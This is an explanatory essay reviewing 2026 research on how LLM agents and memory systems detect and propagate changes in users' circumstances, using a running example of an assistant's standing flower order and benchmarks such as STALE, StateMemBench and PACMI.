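An agent also needs to detect when a plan is no longer pending. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that keeps pending plans in a separate list. When something new happens, the agent decides whether to act, gather more information or wait. The software removes a one-off plan once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it, but keeps recurring plans for next time.

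On PM-Bench, this memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.52 to 0.76 and cut its false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 10%. The best rival memory reached 0.73 with slightly fewer false alarms, so the evidence for this particular design is modest. Bei and colleagues caution that taking an action doesn't prove that the user's goal was achieved; a florist, for example, may accept an order and never deliver it.

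People have trouble letting go of finished plans too. *Aftereffects and deactivation of completed prospective memory intentions*, a 2020 review by Marcus Möschl and colleagues, covers 20 years of research on whether an intention stops influencing people once they have carried it out. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes the usual experiment. Participants sort digits, for example, and press the space bar whenever a certain symbol appears. The experimenter then tells them the space-bar task is over, but the symbol keeps appearing.

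*Failing to Forget* (Scullin and Bugg, 2013) reports that about 25% of participants still made an old response when it was no longer required. People can make this error even with a plan they never carried out. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, the researchers cancelled a task before its cue had appeared, and some participants later responded to the cue anyway. More of them did so when a red or blue background made the cue stand out.

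Su and colleagues compare their models' errors to these lapses. The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't have to suppress a habit and the old plan is in the text it reads. Also, about a quarter of people still made the mistake after being told that a task was over, whereas none of the models prepared for the event after being told that the date had passed.

That remedy requires a recorded date. Maya's assistant has one for the hip operation but not for Ruth's death. Unless Maya reports the death, the assistant has to infer it from clues such as the eulogy.

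## Noticing a change that nobody announces

People seldom tell their software that someone has died. Maya's assistant is more likely to find that an email to her aunt Ruth has bounced, that Maya's calendar contains a funeral, or that a cousin has written to Maya, "Ruth loved that garden." But Ruth may have retired and lost her work address, the funeral may be for a colleague's father, and the cousin may have used the past tense because Ruth moved to a flat. The assistant could send flowers for Ruth's birthday after her death if it ignores all these signs, or offer Maya condolences while Ruth is still alive if it treats each sign as proof.

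### How much one message should change

Whether Ruth is alive is a *hidden state*: it can change between messages, and the agent has to infer it from clues. Chao and colleagues based this view of memory partly on hidden Markov models, a standard way to describe such situations mathematically. An agent using one would lower its confidence that Ruth is alive while no news arrives, at the persistence rate for that kind of fact. When a clue arrived, it would revise its confidence, using Bayes' rule to weigh how well each possibility explains the clue.

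Suppose a year has passed since anyone confirmed that Ruth was alive. At the illustrative rate of 2% a year, the chance that she has died is 2%. Then the cousin's message arrives. Suppose that a cousin would send something like it with probability 0.3 if Ruth had died, and 0.003 if she hadn't. The agent multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability of the message:

- Ruth has died: 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006
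- Ruth is alive: 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.00294

The new chance that Ruth has died is the first number's share of the total:

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.00294) ≈ 0.67

One short message has raised the chance that Ruth has died from 2% to 67%. That is enough to stop the order, since flowers that arrive a day late do little harm, but not enough to send condolences, because there is still a one in three chance that she is alive.

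The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If this cousin often uses the past tense about living relatives, so that the second probability is 0.03, the chance that Ruth has died is 17%. If Ruth is a young aunt with a starting chance of 0.3%, the original message raises it to 23%. The agent shouldn't take the 67% literally, but under all three sets of guesses the message is a good reason to find out more before ordering.

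An agent can also combine clues. Suppose an email to Ruth then bounces, and a bounce is five times more likely if she has died than if she is alive. The odds that she has died go from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or 91%. This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent given whether Ruth has died. Two cousins who use the past tense in the same family chat may be copying each other, so the agent should count them as little more than one clue.

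### Two conditions for an implicit conflict

Language models don't normally do this arithmetic. They read the messages and write an answer, which may ignore the clue. STALE, the benchmark that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether the answer takes the clue into account.

Every scenario in the benchmark contains an *implicit conflict*. A new message, together with ordinary knowledge of the world, shows that a belief based on an earlier message is now false, but neither the new message nor any message between the two openly withdraws that belief. If a user writes "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I now drive", the case doesn't count because the user has announced the change.

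Half of the conflicts concern a single fact. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. Both remarks are about where the user lives. The other half are *propagated conflicts*, in which a change in one fact undermines a belief about a different fact, as when the broken leg rules out cycling to work. The user doesn't state the link between the two facts, so the model has to infer it.

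The first condition is strict because it requires the new message to rule out the old belief. Maya's eulogy doesn't conflict with the flower order by this standard, because the eulogy may be for another aunt. Many real clues also only suggest that a belief is out of date, so STALE probably covers the easier part of the problem.

### How the researchers built and marked the test

Chao and colleagues listed 104 features of everyday life, such as bedtime, debt and commuting. For each scenario, one language model invented a person and a statement about one of these features, and another wrote a later statement that undermined the first. The prompt for propagated conflicts described the model as "an award-winning mystery novelist" who planted clues in casual conversation. A model then checked that both statements were plausible, that they conflicted and that neither made the conflict obvious.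 It sent failures back for another attempt.

At least one team member reviewed each scenario that passed, and edited or rejected it if the connection was too loose or too obvious. This left 400 scenarios, 200 of each type. The researchers hid each pair of statements in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long, and filtered the other sessions so that none contained a further clue. They also dated the questions so that the change still mattered, which meant that a question about cycling had to come before the leg healed.

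Each scenario has three questions. In the researchers' example, a user who loves cycling ten miles to the office later complains about wearing a leg cast for another six weeks.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("state resolution") | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Recognises that this may no longer be true |
| Presupposing ("premise resistance") | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route should they try tomorrow? | Points out the problem instead of suggesting a route |
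| Everyday request ("implicit policy adaptation") | I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. How should I get there? | Suggests a taxi, for example |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, marked the answers. Its marks matched human marks on 95.8% of 240 answers. It wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected eight. Seven of those eight were replies to everyday requests, so the scores for those requests may be slightly too low.

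### Recognising a change without applying it

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine standalone models that Chao and colleagues tested, with 55.2% overall. Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

| Model | Type of conflict | Direct | Presupposing | Everyday request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
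| Qwen3.5-27B | One fact | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | One fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Presupposing questions, which take the old fact for granted, caused the most errors. On conflicts about one fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly but only 30% of presupposing ones. So in at least 62% of these scenarios, it treated the old fact as out of date when asked directly but relied on it when the question presupposed it.

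This is the most worrying result for standing instructions, because "send Ruth her birthday flowers" takes it for granted that Ruth is alive.

The models' failures are partly defensible, because a question that presupposes an old fact is some evidence that the fact still holds. If Maya asks in May for help choosing a card for Ruth, the agent should become more confident that Ruth is alive. But a model could pass just by mentioning the change, so it's hard to excuse saying nothing. The defence doesn't apply at all to a standing instruction, because a timer triggers the order and what Maya wrote two years ago is no evidence about anything that has happened since.

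Everyday requests show a smaller gap. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of one-fact changes when asked directly, but took only 39% into account when the user just wanted help. Even CUPMem, a memory system the researchers built to handle such changes, scored 91% on the direct questions and 32% on the requests for help.

Some of this gap may come from the wording of the direct questions. Asking whether the user *still* cycles hints that something may have changed. Something has changed in every STALE scenario, so a model that always replied "not any more" would score 100% on direct questions. Gemini's 92% therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish facts that have changed from facts that haven't.

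Outdated assumptions are also hard to spot in a finished answer. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had several models check draft answers to STALE-style questions for such assumptions. The checkers found between 44% and 100% of them in answers to direct and presupposing questions, but only 6% to 38% in answers to everyday requests, where GPT-5.5 found 38%. A list of weekend outings near Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so. Similarly, a florist's order form has no line stating that the recipient is alive, so an agent that only proofreads the order will find nothing wrong.

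### Finding the new evidence and still not using it

Chao and colleagues found that only a minority of failures with LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tried, happened because the model never saw the new evidence.

LightMem retrieved 20 notes for each question. For direct and presupposing questions, the notes included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. Even with that evidence available, the system failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the presupposing ones.

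The problem started when LightMem stored the new message. It looked up the three most closely related notes, which included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. The old and new notes then both stayed in memory. For direct questions, the old note ranked first 88% of the time and the new one 5%.

In one scenario, a user who had been based in Seattle mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for local resources on the assumption that the user lived in Seattle, it gave Seattle advice. The old note about Seattle ranked first in that search, and the best note about Austin ranked tenth.

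The 3.3% figure comes from one system running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might have marked more notes. But marking a note is not always enough. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marks a fact as invalid when storing new information, but its default search ignores the mark. In the same study's tests on real facts, ordinary similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than choosing between two versions at random.

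Chao and colleagues also measured *attention* in two Qwen models, the weights that control how much information a model takes from each earlier token as it processes a new one. Attention from the question to both the old and new sessions was clearly stronger than to neighbouring filler. Attention from the new session to the old one was hardly stronger than to filler, so there was little sign that the models had reconciled the two before the question arrived. Correct answers to everyday requests tended to go with relatively more attention to the new session, especially in the middle layers.

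These measurements don't establish that low attention to the new session causes the errors. Attention weights don't fully determine what a model writes, and each group contained at most 20 examples. The researchers left out presupposing questions, the hardest kind, because the models had answered too few of them correctly. The measure also averages over every token in a session, so a strong link from the one sentence about the leg cast could disappear among dozens of sentences of small talk.

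### Scores since May

Newer models may well do better, but the published figures don't allow a clean comparison because they don't measure Claude Sonnet 5 by itself. Sun and He ran all 400 scenarios with Sonnet 5 writing the answers and additional software checking and repairing them. The combination scored 73.6%, and an earlier version of the software scored 68.6%.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the propagated conflicts as a story about a team in which one agent leaves, four others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns. With the best of the study's simpler memory methods, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, a Qwen3.5 model 30% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 27%. The more advanced Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the original propagated conflicts. The rewritten test is therefore probably easier for Gemini models, so the 70% is not evidence of progress since May.

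Nobody appears to have published scores on the original test for the strongest recent models without extra software. The 55.2% is best treated as a result from spring 2026, and the gap between direct and presupposing questions is worth checking in any newer model.

### When the user does announce the change

If models only had trouble inferring unstated changes, they should do well when the user states a change outright. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with StateMemBench, a set of 234 conversations and 322 questions about research projects, shopping and personal finance.

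In one of their examples, a user sets a standing rule that a quarterly bonus should stay in the checking account if it is below $1,900, and that as much as possible should go into a retirement account if it is above $6,200. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user enthusiastically announces that the retirement account will get it. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks whether to fill up the retirement account "like last time". The correct answer is to leave the money in checking, because the rule still applies and this bonus is below $1,900.

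The models did badly even when given the whole conversation. GPT-5.4 Nano answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each got 14.9% right. On 64% of questions, DeepSeek gave the outdated answer that the researchers had predicted. The pattern in STALE therefore doesn't depend entirely on hard inferences, since models also fail to apply changes that are stated plainly in their context.

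Unlike STALE, this benchmark includes 39 questions for which the old answer is still right. A-Mem, a memory system that keeps linked notes, got 95% of these right when running on DeepSeek, but only 6% of the questions where a value had changed and the user's earlier commitment was no longer valid. A system that could tell the two situations apart would do well on both, so A-Mem seems to have few false alarms because it tends to keep old values.

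The low scores don't mean that models make this mistake most of the time in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues kept scenarios with a change only if a weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the outdated answer in at least three of five attempts. They also ran DeepSeek on 306 questions from LongMemEval, an older benchmark without this filter, and put all the relevant evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek failed 36 questions, and two automated judges agreed that 16 of those failures, or about 5% of all the questions, came from an outdated or incomplete understanding of the facts.

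The models were also fairly small and ran with reasoning turned off. In a separate check on 50 LongMemEval questions, DeepSeek scored 84% with reasoning off and 76% with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. A more specific instruction did help DeepSeek with A-Mem, so the information it needed was evidently available. On 60 StateMemBench questions, it scored 52% when it first summarised the relevant information, and 75% when it first listed each change in order and the current value.

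*Supersede* (2026) found a similar gap in agents with limited memory, and neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed it.

### A contradiction is not always a change

An agent that learns to trust the latest statement will also make mistakes, because not every later statement is a true update. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on the simulated histories of 12 users, each spread over about 52 sessions. Some later statements were true updates, such as a new job. Others falsely contradicted something that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. Others only looked contradictory, as when a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

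LangMem was the best system on true updates, with 50% correct, but scored only 19% when it had to keep a fact despite a false contradiction. MemOS scored 38% on true updates and 44% on false contradictions. The averages across all six systems were 36% and 29%, respectively.

Knowing how long each kind of fact lasts helps an agent tell a change from a mistake. A user who mentions a new job has probably changed jobs, but if they mention a new birthplace, one of the two birthplaces must be wrong. It could be the first, since the user may be correcting an earlier slip. MemConflict always treats the first birthplace as true, but an agent in real use would have to ask the user.

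LangMem showed much the same pattern as LightMem. It retrieved the right memory for 78% of questions about updates but answered 50% correctly, so it must have had the right memory and still failed on at least 28% of them. But for most systems and kinds of conflict in the study, most errors occurred because the right memory wasn't among the three retrieved. Mem0 retrieved it for only 20% of questions about updates.

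A developer needs to measure retrieval and use separately, because better search would help Mem0 far more than LangMem. *EvalMem* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the general difficulty. All seven memory systems in that study scored lower on conversations in which the user's circumstances changed than on a different benchmark, by 7.3 percentage points on average. Other differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the drop.

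### A scorpion in a boot

STALE may reward agents for concluding too much. To illustrate a propagated conflict, Chao and colleagues describe a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland. The user later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot and says relentless dry heat drove it indoors. Bark scorpions live in deserts, so the researchers treat the belief that the user lives in Portland as false.

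But the user could be on holiday. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 200 Portland residents moves to a desert region within a year, and that 1 in 200 is travelling in one on any given day. If someone who lives there is three times as likely as a traveller to send such a message, the chance that the user has moved is 75%. That is high enough to justify asking before posting a parcel to Portland, but not replacing the address. The figures would have to be much more lopsided to justify certainty.

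Another of their scenarios has better evidence that the user has moved. The user once worried about coastal damp coming through the window seals, and later describes sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering system for agave plants. Travellers rarely look after a desert garden. LightMem retrieved this evidence but still wrongly recommended sealing the windows against moisture.

The marking rules treat uncertainty unevenly. An answer to a direct question passes if it recognises that the old fact may be out of date, so a cautious agent can do well on the scorpion question. For an everyday request, the answer has to follow the new state, and the marker fails answers that are too vague. An agent that asks "Are you still in Portland?" before recommending a restaurant might lose the point, even though asking is sensible.

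Developers who target such scores could end up with agents that treat hints as facts. Suppose Maya's mother had two sisters, and the eulogy was for the other one. An agent that assumed Ruth had died would cancel the standing order, and Ruth would get no flowers on her first birthday after losing her sister.

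## Carrying a change through to everything that depended on it

Suppose Maya's assistant has inferred from her messages that she and her partner broke up in February. Its notes still record that her partner agrees to her spending from the shared account, that the couple are going to Lisbon in August, and that her partner is her emergency contact. Nobody has contradicted these notes. The assistant has to work out which ones the breakup puts in doubt, because the flower order depends on one of them.

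### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

Logicians had a theory of how to change beliefs long before there were language models. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version, the AGM model, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K*, which includes everything that follows logically from them. To *revise* *K* by a new sentence *p*, the agent removes enough beliefs that *K* no longer implies "not *p*", and then adds *p*:

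*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent should give up as few of them as possible, but logic alone often doesn't settle which ones. Suppose the agent believes that the account is open, that the card is valid, and that a valid card on an open account always works. If the bank refuses the payment, at least one of these beliefs is false, but any of them could be. In one version of belief revision theory, the agent ranks its beliefs by how useful they are and gives up the least useful first.

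If *p* contradicts nothing in *K*, the agent adds it and removes nothing. This rule is sensible when the agent is learning more about a world that stays the same, but it can go wrong when the world changes. Katsuno and Mendelzon made this objection in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991). Aravanis (2021) traces it to an example about a book and a magazine.

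An agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. A robot then puts the book on the floor. "The book is on the floor" contradicts nothing the agent believes, so under AGM revision the agent adds it and concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. But the magazine may have been there all along, and putting the book down wouldn't have moved it.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate operation for such cases, called *update*. The agent takes each situation it considers possible, changes it just enough to make the new sentence true, and keeps all the results. If the book was already on the floor, nothing changes. If the magazine was there, both are there now. The agent therefore knows the book is on the floor but is unsure about the magazine.

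A death or a breakup calls for an update rather than a correction, because the old belief was true when the agent recorded it. The difference matters most for what the agent concludes about the past. If Maya says the shared account was only ever meant for rent, she is correcting a mistake, so last year's flowers also came out of the wrong account and she may owe her partner money. A breakup in February doesn't make last May's payment wrong. The agent needs to record whether the news was a correction or a change and, for a change, when it happened.

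### Withdrawing a belief when its reason fails

Neither operation is enough to stop the payment. "Maya and her partner have separated" doesn't contradict "her partner agrees to the spending", since some couples share an account for months after separating. An agent that gives up as few beliefs as possible will therefore keep believing it has permission, unless somebody has written a rule that connects the separation to the permission. The permission may still be valid, but the agent no longer has a reason to believe it is.

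Jon Doyle's 1979 *truth maintenance system* keeps track of those reasons. It stores each belief with one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the program checks whether each belief that relied on it has another justification. Any that don't also go out, and the program repeats the check for the beliefs that relied on them.

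Maya's order might look like this:

| Belief | Reason on record | After the breakup |
|---|---|---|
| Maya and her partner are together | Maya said so in January | Out |
| Her partner agrees to the spending | They are together | Out |
| The agent may charge the shared account | Her partner agrees, and the account is open | Out |
| The account is open | The bank's system showed this | In |
| Ruth would enjoy flowers | She is alive and likes them | In |
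| Maya wants Ruth to have flowers on 14 May | Her standing instruction | In |

The agent still has a reason to send flowers but no longer has an account to charge. This is the right result, because cancelling the order would be a mistake too.

"Out" means the agent has no reason left to believe something, which is different from believing the opposite. If Maya's partner had written in March, "keep using the joint account until we close it", the permission would have a second justification and stay "in". Doyle's system also lets a justification depend on the *absence* of a belief. The agent can believe that Ruth is alive because she was alive last May and it has no news of her death. News of her death would automatically remove that justification.

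All this depends on recording the reasons for each conclusion. In Doyle's design, the program that draws a conclusion also reports the reasons for it. A language model that writes a note about a user normally leaves out what the note is based on.

### Predicting what a change affects

In CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' memory system, a language model uses common sense to predict which parts of the user's life a change might affect, because it has no recorded reasons to follow. The system sorts notes into ten areas, such as health, finances and living arrangements, which contain 33 slots. A slot such as the user's home location normally holds one current value, while a slot for financial constraints can hold several.

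CUPMem works as follows:

1. After each chat session, a language model picks out remarks about the user's present situation and ignores purely historical ones. It turns each into a proposed update with a slot, a new value, a supporting quotation and a confidence score.
2. The software compares the proposal with existing notes in the same slot. It may add a note, refine or replace an old one, or do nothing.
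3. It then looks for other notes that the change may have undermined. It searches the area the change belongs to, further areas that the model predicts, and a limited number of notes from everywhere else in case the prediction missed something.
4. A model labels each old note it finds as *keep*, *stale*, *replace* or *unknown*. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe to use but the evidence doesn't establish a new one.
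5. When a question arrives, the software works out what the question takes for granted and checks this against the labels. It answers from active notes, treats stale ones as history, and doesn't let the old value of an unknown slot serve as a premise.

Suppose Maya mentions in March that she is viewing one-bedroom flats and learning to cook for one. CUPMem would file this under living arrangements. To protect the flower order, its search would have to extend to her finances and label her partner's permission "unknown". Ruth's death would be harder to file, because the slots describe the user and none is obviously meant to record whether a relative is alive. The closest is probably "stable social context".

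CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 55.2% without a memory system. The gain from CUPMem was largest on presupposing questions. GPT-4o mini alone got none of these right, and with CUPMem it got 78% right when one fact had changed and 75% when the conflict was propagated.

On everyday requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A likely reason is that its final check starts from the question's assumptions, and "How should I get to the office?" assumes nothing about cycling. If so, an agent could get better results by writing out the assumptions behind a standing instruction. "Send the flowers" would become "Send the flowers, given that Ruth is alive and Maya's partner agrees to pay", which is closer to the questions CUPMem handles well.

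The 68.0% score calls for some caution. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem in response to failures they had seen on the same benchmark, although they fixed the list of slots before the evaluation and didn't use test scenarios to write it. Every STALE scenario also involves a change, so the score doesn't measure how often CUPMem retires a note that is still true.

### Following links between notes

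Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, took an approach much closer to Doyle's. Their system stores notes in a graph with two kinds of link: one note *supports* another, or a decision *uses* a note. It gives every note one of four validity states:

| State | When a note gets it | Maya's notes after the breakup |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The change doesn't reach it | Ruth likes peonies |
| Needs verification | A note that supported it has changed | Her partner agrees to the spending |
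| Historical only | It used a note that has changed | Charge the flowers to the shared account |
| Superseded | New evidence replaces it directly | Maya and her partner are together |

When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with existing notes and identifies those it directly replaces. Ordinary code marks these notes as superseded, then follows the links outwards from them and marks each note it reaches. If two paths lead to the same note, the code assigns it the more severe of the two states.

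The states then affect which notes the agent retrieves. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to an active note's search score and subtracts 0.22 from a superseded note's. For a question about the past, superseded notes get the bonus instead. The five highest-scoring notes go to the model that writes the answer. A separate check compares the question's assumptions with the superseded and current facts. If the question relies on something outdated, the software adds the old and new facts to the prompt.

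Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with six notes, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question asked about the current state, another presupposed the old fact, and the third asked about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers. The best alternative, modelled on the linked-note system A-Mem, made 29, all on questions that presupposed the old fact.

Most of the advantage came from checking the question's assumptions. Without this check, errors on the 100 presupposing questions rose from 3 to 50. Without spreading changes through the graph, total errors rose only from 3 to 11 (*p* = 0.057). If spreading made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. So the test doesn't establish that spreading improves answers, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

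The test's design also gave spreading little chance to help. Each case had only six old notes, and the new evidence was among the five retrieved items 98.7% of the time, so the model could usually see what had changed. The questions Wang and colleagues print are also about the changed fact itself, such as the user's home city. A fairer test of spreading would have the agent carry out a plan two links away from the changed fact, after it could no longer see the new evidence.

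PACMI also didn't have to find the links, because the benchmark supplied them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the decisive missing experiment is a comparison of correct links, links that a model infers from text, and deliberately corrupted links. Until somebody runs it, PACMI's results apply only to an agent that already has a record of what depends on what.

Their comparison with CUPMem is less informative because they tested their own simplified version. It replaces old values but doesn't look for effects in other areas, which is a large part of what the original does. The simplified version scored 80% overall and 43% on presupposing questions, but the original might have done better.

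### Why old facts should stay on record

Overwriting the old note is the simplest way to handle a change, but it can lose information about the past. Wang and colleagues also tested this approach, using a system in which a language model rewrote the affected notes. It answered every question about the present correctly, but only 42% of questions about the past. In one case, after changing a user's profession from accountant to data scientist, it couldn't name the earlier profession. PACMI, which marks old notes without changing their text, answered all 100 questions about the past correctly.

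Maya might need the old information to question a charge from last year or to settle what she and her partner owe each other. Keeping it also lets the assistant undo its mistakes. If the assistant wrongly concludes from the eulogy that Ruth has died, it can restore a note it marked inactive, but not one it overwrote.

Repeated rewriting can also damage information that was never out of date. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

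In a larger experiment, the researchers changed what the model could do to its notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

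Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but their figures support this only narrowly. The gain was 20.8 points when the model could delete but not edit, and 20.0 when it could only add and couldn't see the earlier lessons. Either way, the original records worked best. Stronger models had the same trouble when a coding agent managed its own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes. With them, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400.

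These lessons were about solving puzzles, so the loss may not be the same size for facts about people. "Ruth lives at 12 Mill Lane" has less to lose than a lesson, which can lose the conditions under which it applies. But "her partner is happy to pay for family presents while they are saving together" could easily be shortened to "her partner pays for family presents", which leaves out the condition that no longer holds after the breakup. This is another reason to follow Panthi and colleagues' advice and keep the user's own words alongside any summary.

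### Revising when news arrives or when the agent acts

CUPMem revises its notes when it stores new information. Sun and He's software, StateAuditor, leaves the notes unchanged and checks the model's draft reply instead. Checking only what the draft states explicitly would miss most hidden assumptions, so StateAuditor also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks, for each change, whether the draft fits the current situation.

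For each change that seems relevant, a model must list the old and new values, quote a message as evidence for each, and describe how the change affects the draft. Ordinary code then checks that the quotations are real and that the one for the new value comes from a later message. Depending on the result, the software rewrites the draft, alerts the user to the outdated assumption, or adds a question.

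Claude Sonnet 5's drafts scored 39.5% on STALE unchecked and 73.6% after the newer of StateAuditor's two versions checked them. On everyday requests, the newer version raised the score from 63.5% to 80.5% when one fact had changed, and from 49% to 75.5% for propagated conflicts. These scores are far above CUPMem's 32% and 43%, but Sonnet 5 is a far stronger model than CUPMem's GPT-4o mini, so the gap doesn't show that checking answers works better than revising notes. Sun and He also tested the newer version on a harder set of 120 scenarios, where it brought no gain.

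The cost of each approach depends on how often it runs. Revising the notes after each of *m* messages costs *ma*, and checking before each of *n* actions costs *nb*, where *a* and *b* are the costs of one revision and one check. Maya may send a thousand messages between one birthday and the next. If a revision and a check cost the same and only the flowers mattered, checking the order each May would be a thousand times cheaper than revising the notes after every message. But the assistant also uses the revised notes for everything else it does, and an assistant that acts fifty times a day on a few new facts would save money by revising its notes once instead of checking before every action.

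CUPMem cost about $0.37 per STALE scenario, which covers 50 chat sessions and three questions. LightMem, which does much less revision, cost about $0.02. StateAuditor cost about $0.34 per scenario, or about $0.11 per question, and added an average of about five seconds to each reply. That delay would annoy someone in a chat but wouldn't matter for a flower order. The prices aren't directly comparable because the systems ran on different models.

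The two approaches also fail differently. An agent that revises on arrival has to predict in March what a remark about one-bedroom flats will mean for an order in May. If it wrongly labels a note stale, the error affects every later action, and Maya may never see why. An agent that waits until it acts has the action's exact requirements, and a mistake affects only that action. But it has to find the evidence among everything Maya has written since, and StateAuditor's search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios. Waiting also leaves less time to fix a problem. If the assistant flags the payment in March, Maya has two months to choose another account, but if it first does so on the morning of 14 May, the flowers may be late.

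For standing instructions, it makes sense to do both. When Maya gives an instruction, the agent can write down the assumptions behind it, which provides the links that PACMI needed an annotator to supply. There are fewer standing instructions than notes, so the agent can check each important piece of news against all their assumptions, then go through the list again just before acting. The list will be incomplete, as McCarthy and Hayes found with their phone call example, but it would at least connect the breakup to the shared account.

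### Invalidating too much

A breakup can affect almost everything in Maya's notes, including her address, her holiday, her emergency contact and the dog's vet. An agent that follows every link could end up doubting most of what it knows about her. Its doubt should usually weaken with each link. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the breakup makes Maya move, a 50% chance that a move changes her route to work, and a 50% chance that a new route makes her leave her gym. The chance that the breakup leads her to leave the gym in this way is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18%, so the agent would usually be wrong to cancel her membership.

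PACMI's rules can do the reverse. They mark the partner's permission, one link from the breakup, as "needs verification", but mark the plan to charge the shared account, one link further on, as "historical only", which is more severe. The plan is still right if the partner still agrees, so it would be safer to mark it "needs verification" too. No system in the study wrongly invalidated a note, but the benchmark couldn't expose this problem because every note downstream of a change was supposed to lose its active status.

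Sun and He did measure false alarms. On 237 test items in which nothing relevant had changed, the earlier version of StateAuditor wrongly treated facts as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of item. The newer version cut that rate to between 0% and 5%, but it detected only 87.5% of real changes, down from 97.5%.

Its check on quotations doesn't catch bad inferences. The code rejected all 900 proposed changes that the researchers had planted with faults such as invented evidence or dates in the wrong order, but it accepted all 290 changes in which the quotations and dates were sound and the later message didn't actually replace the old fact. Maya's eulogy for her other aunt would also pass, since it is a real message with a later date.

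The newer version also rewrote 80% of answers that had no conflict, mostly by adding a question to the user. Automated judges rated between 56% and 94% of a sample of these questions unnecessary. Sun and He then tried a version that repairs clear errors and never adds a question. It rewrote only 3% of the conflict-free answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so they recommend it wherever unnecessary questions are a problem. But it would also omit questions worth asking, such as whether Maya's partner still agrees to the spending.

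## Re-checking the source just before acting

On the morning of 14 May, Maya's assistant checks the bank's system and finds £80 in the shared account, enough for the bouquet. While the model composes the order, the rent goes out. The florist's charge arrives a minute later and overdraws the account, because the balance has changed since the assistant read it.

A source can change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts, in what programmers call the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies this idea to language-model agents, which normally act as if what they read in one step still holds in the next. The gap tends to be wider for an agent than for ordinary software, because a model may think for many seconds between reading and acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a web page can change while a browser agent works out what to do,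 and the agent's click then lands on the changed page. The browser can't check the page and click in a single step, so checking again immediately before the click shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

Both papers deal mostly with attackers who deliberately change something during the gap, but an ordinary rent payment in that time can do the same damage. With a standing instruction, the gap can also last a year.

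### Remedies from databases and the web

The simplest remedy is an expiry time. For example, a cloud storage service can issue a download link that stops working after a few minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks involving links, login tokens and similar items that expire or that the agent has to copy exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%. The score combines errors from acting too late with copying errors, and newer models may do better.

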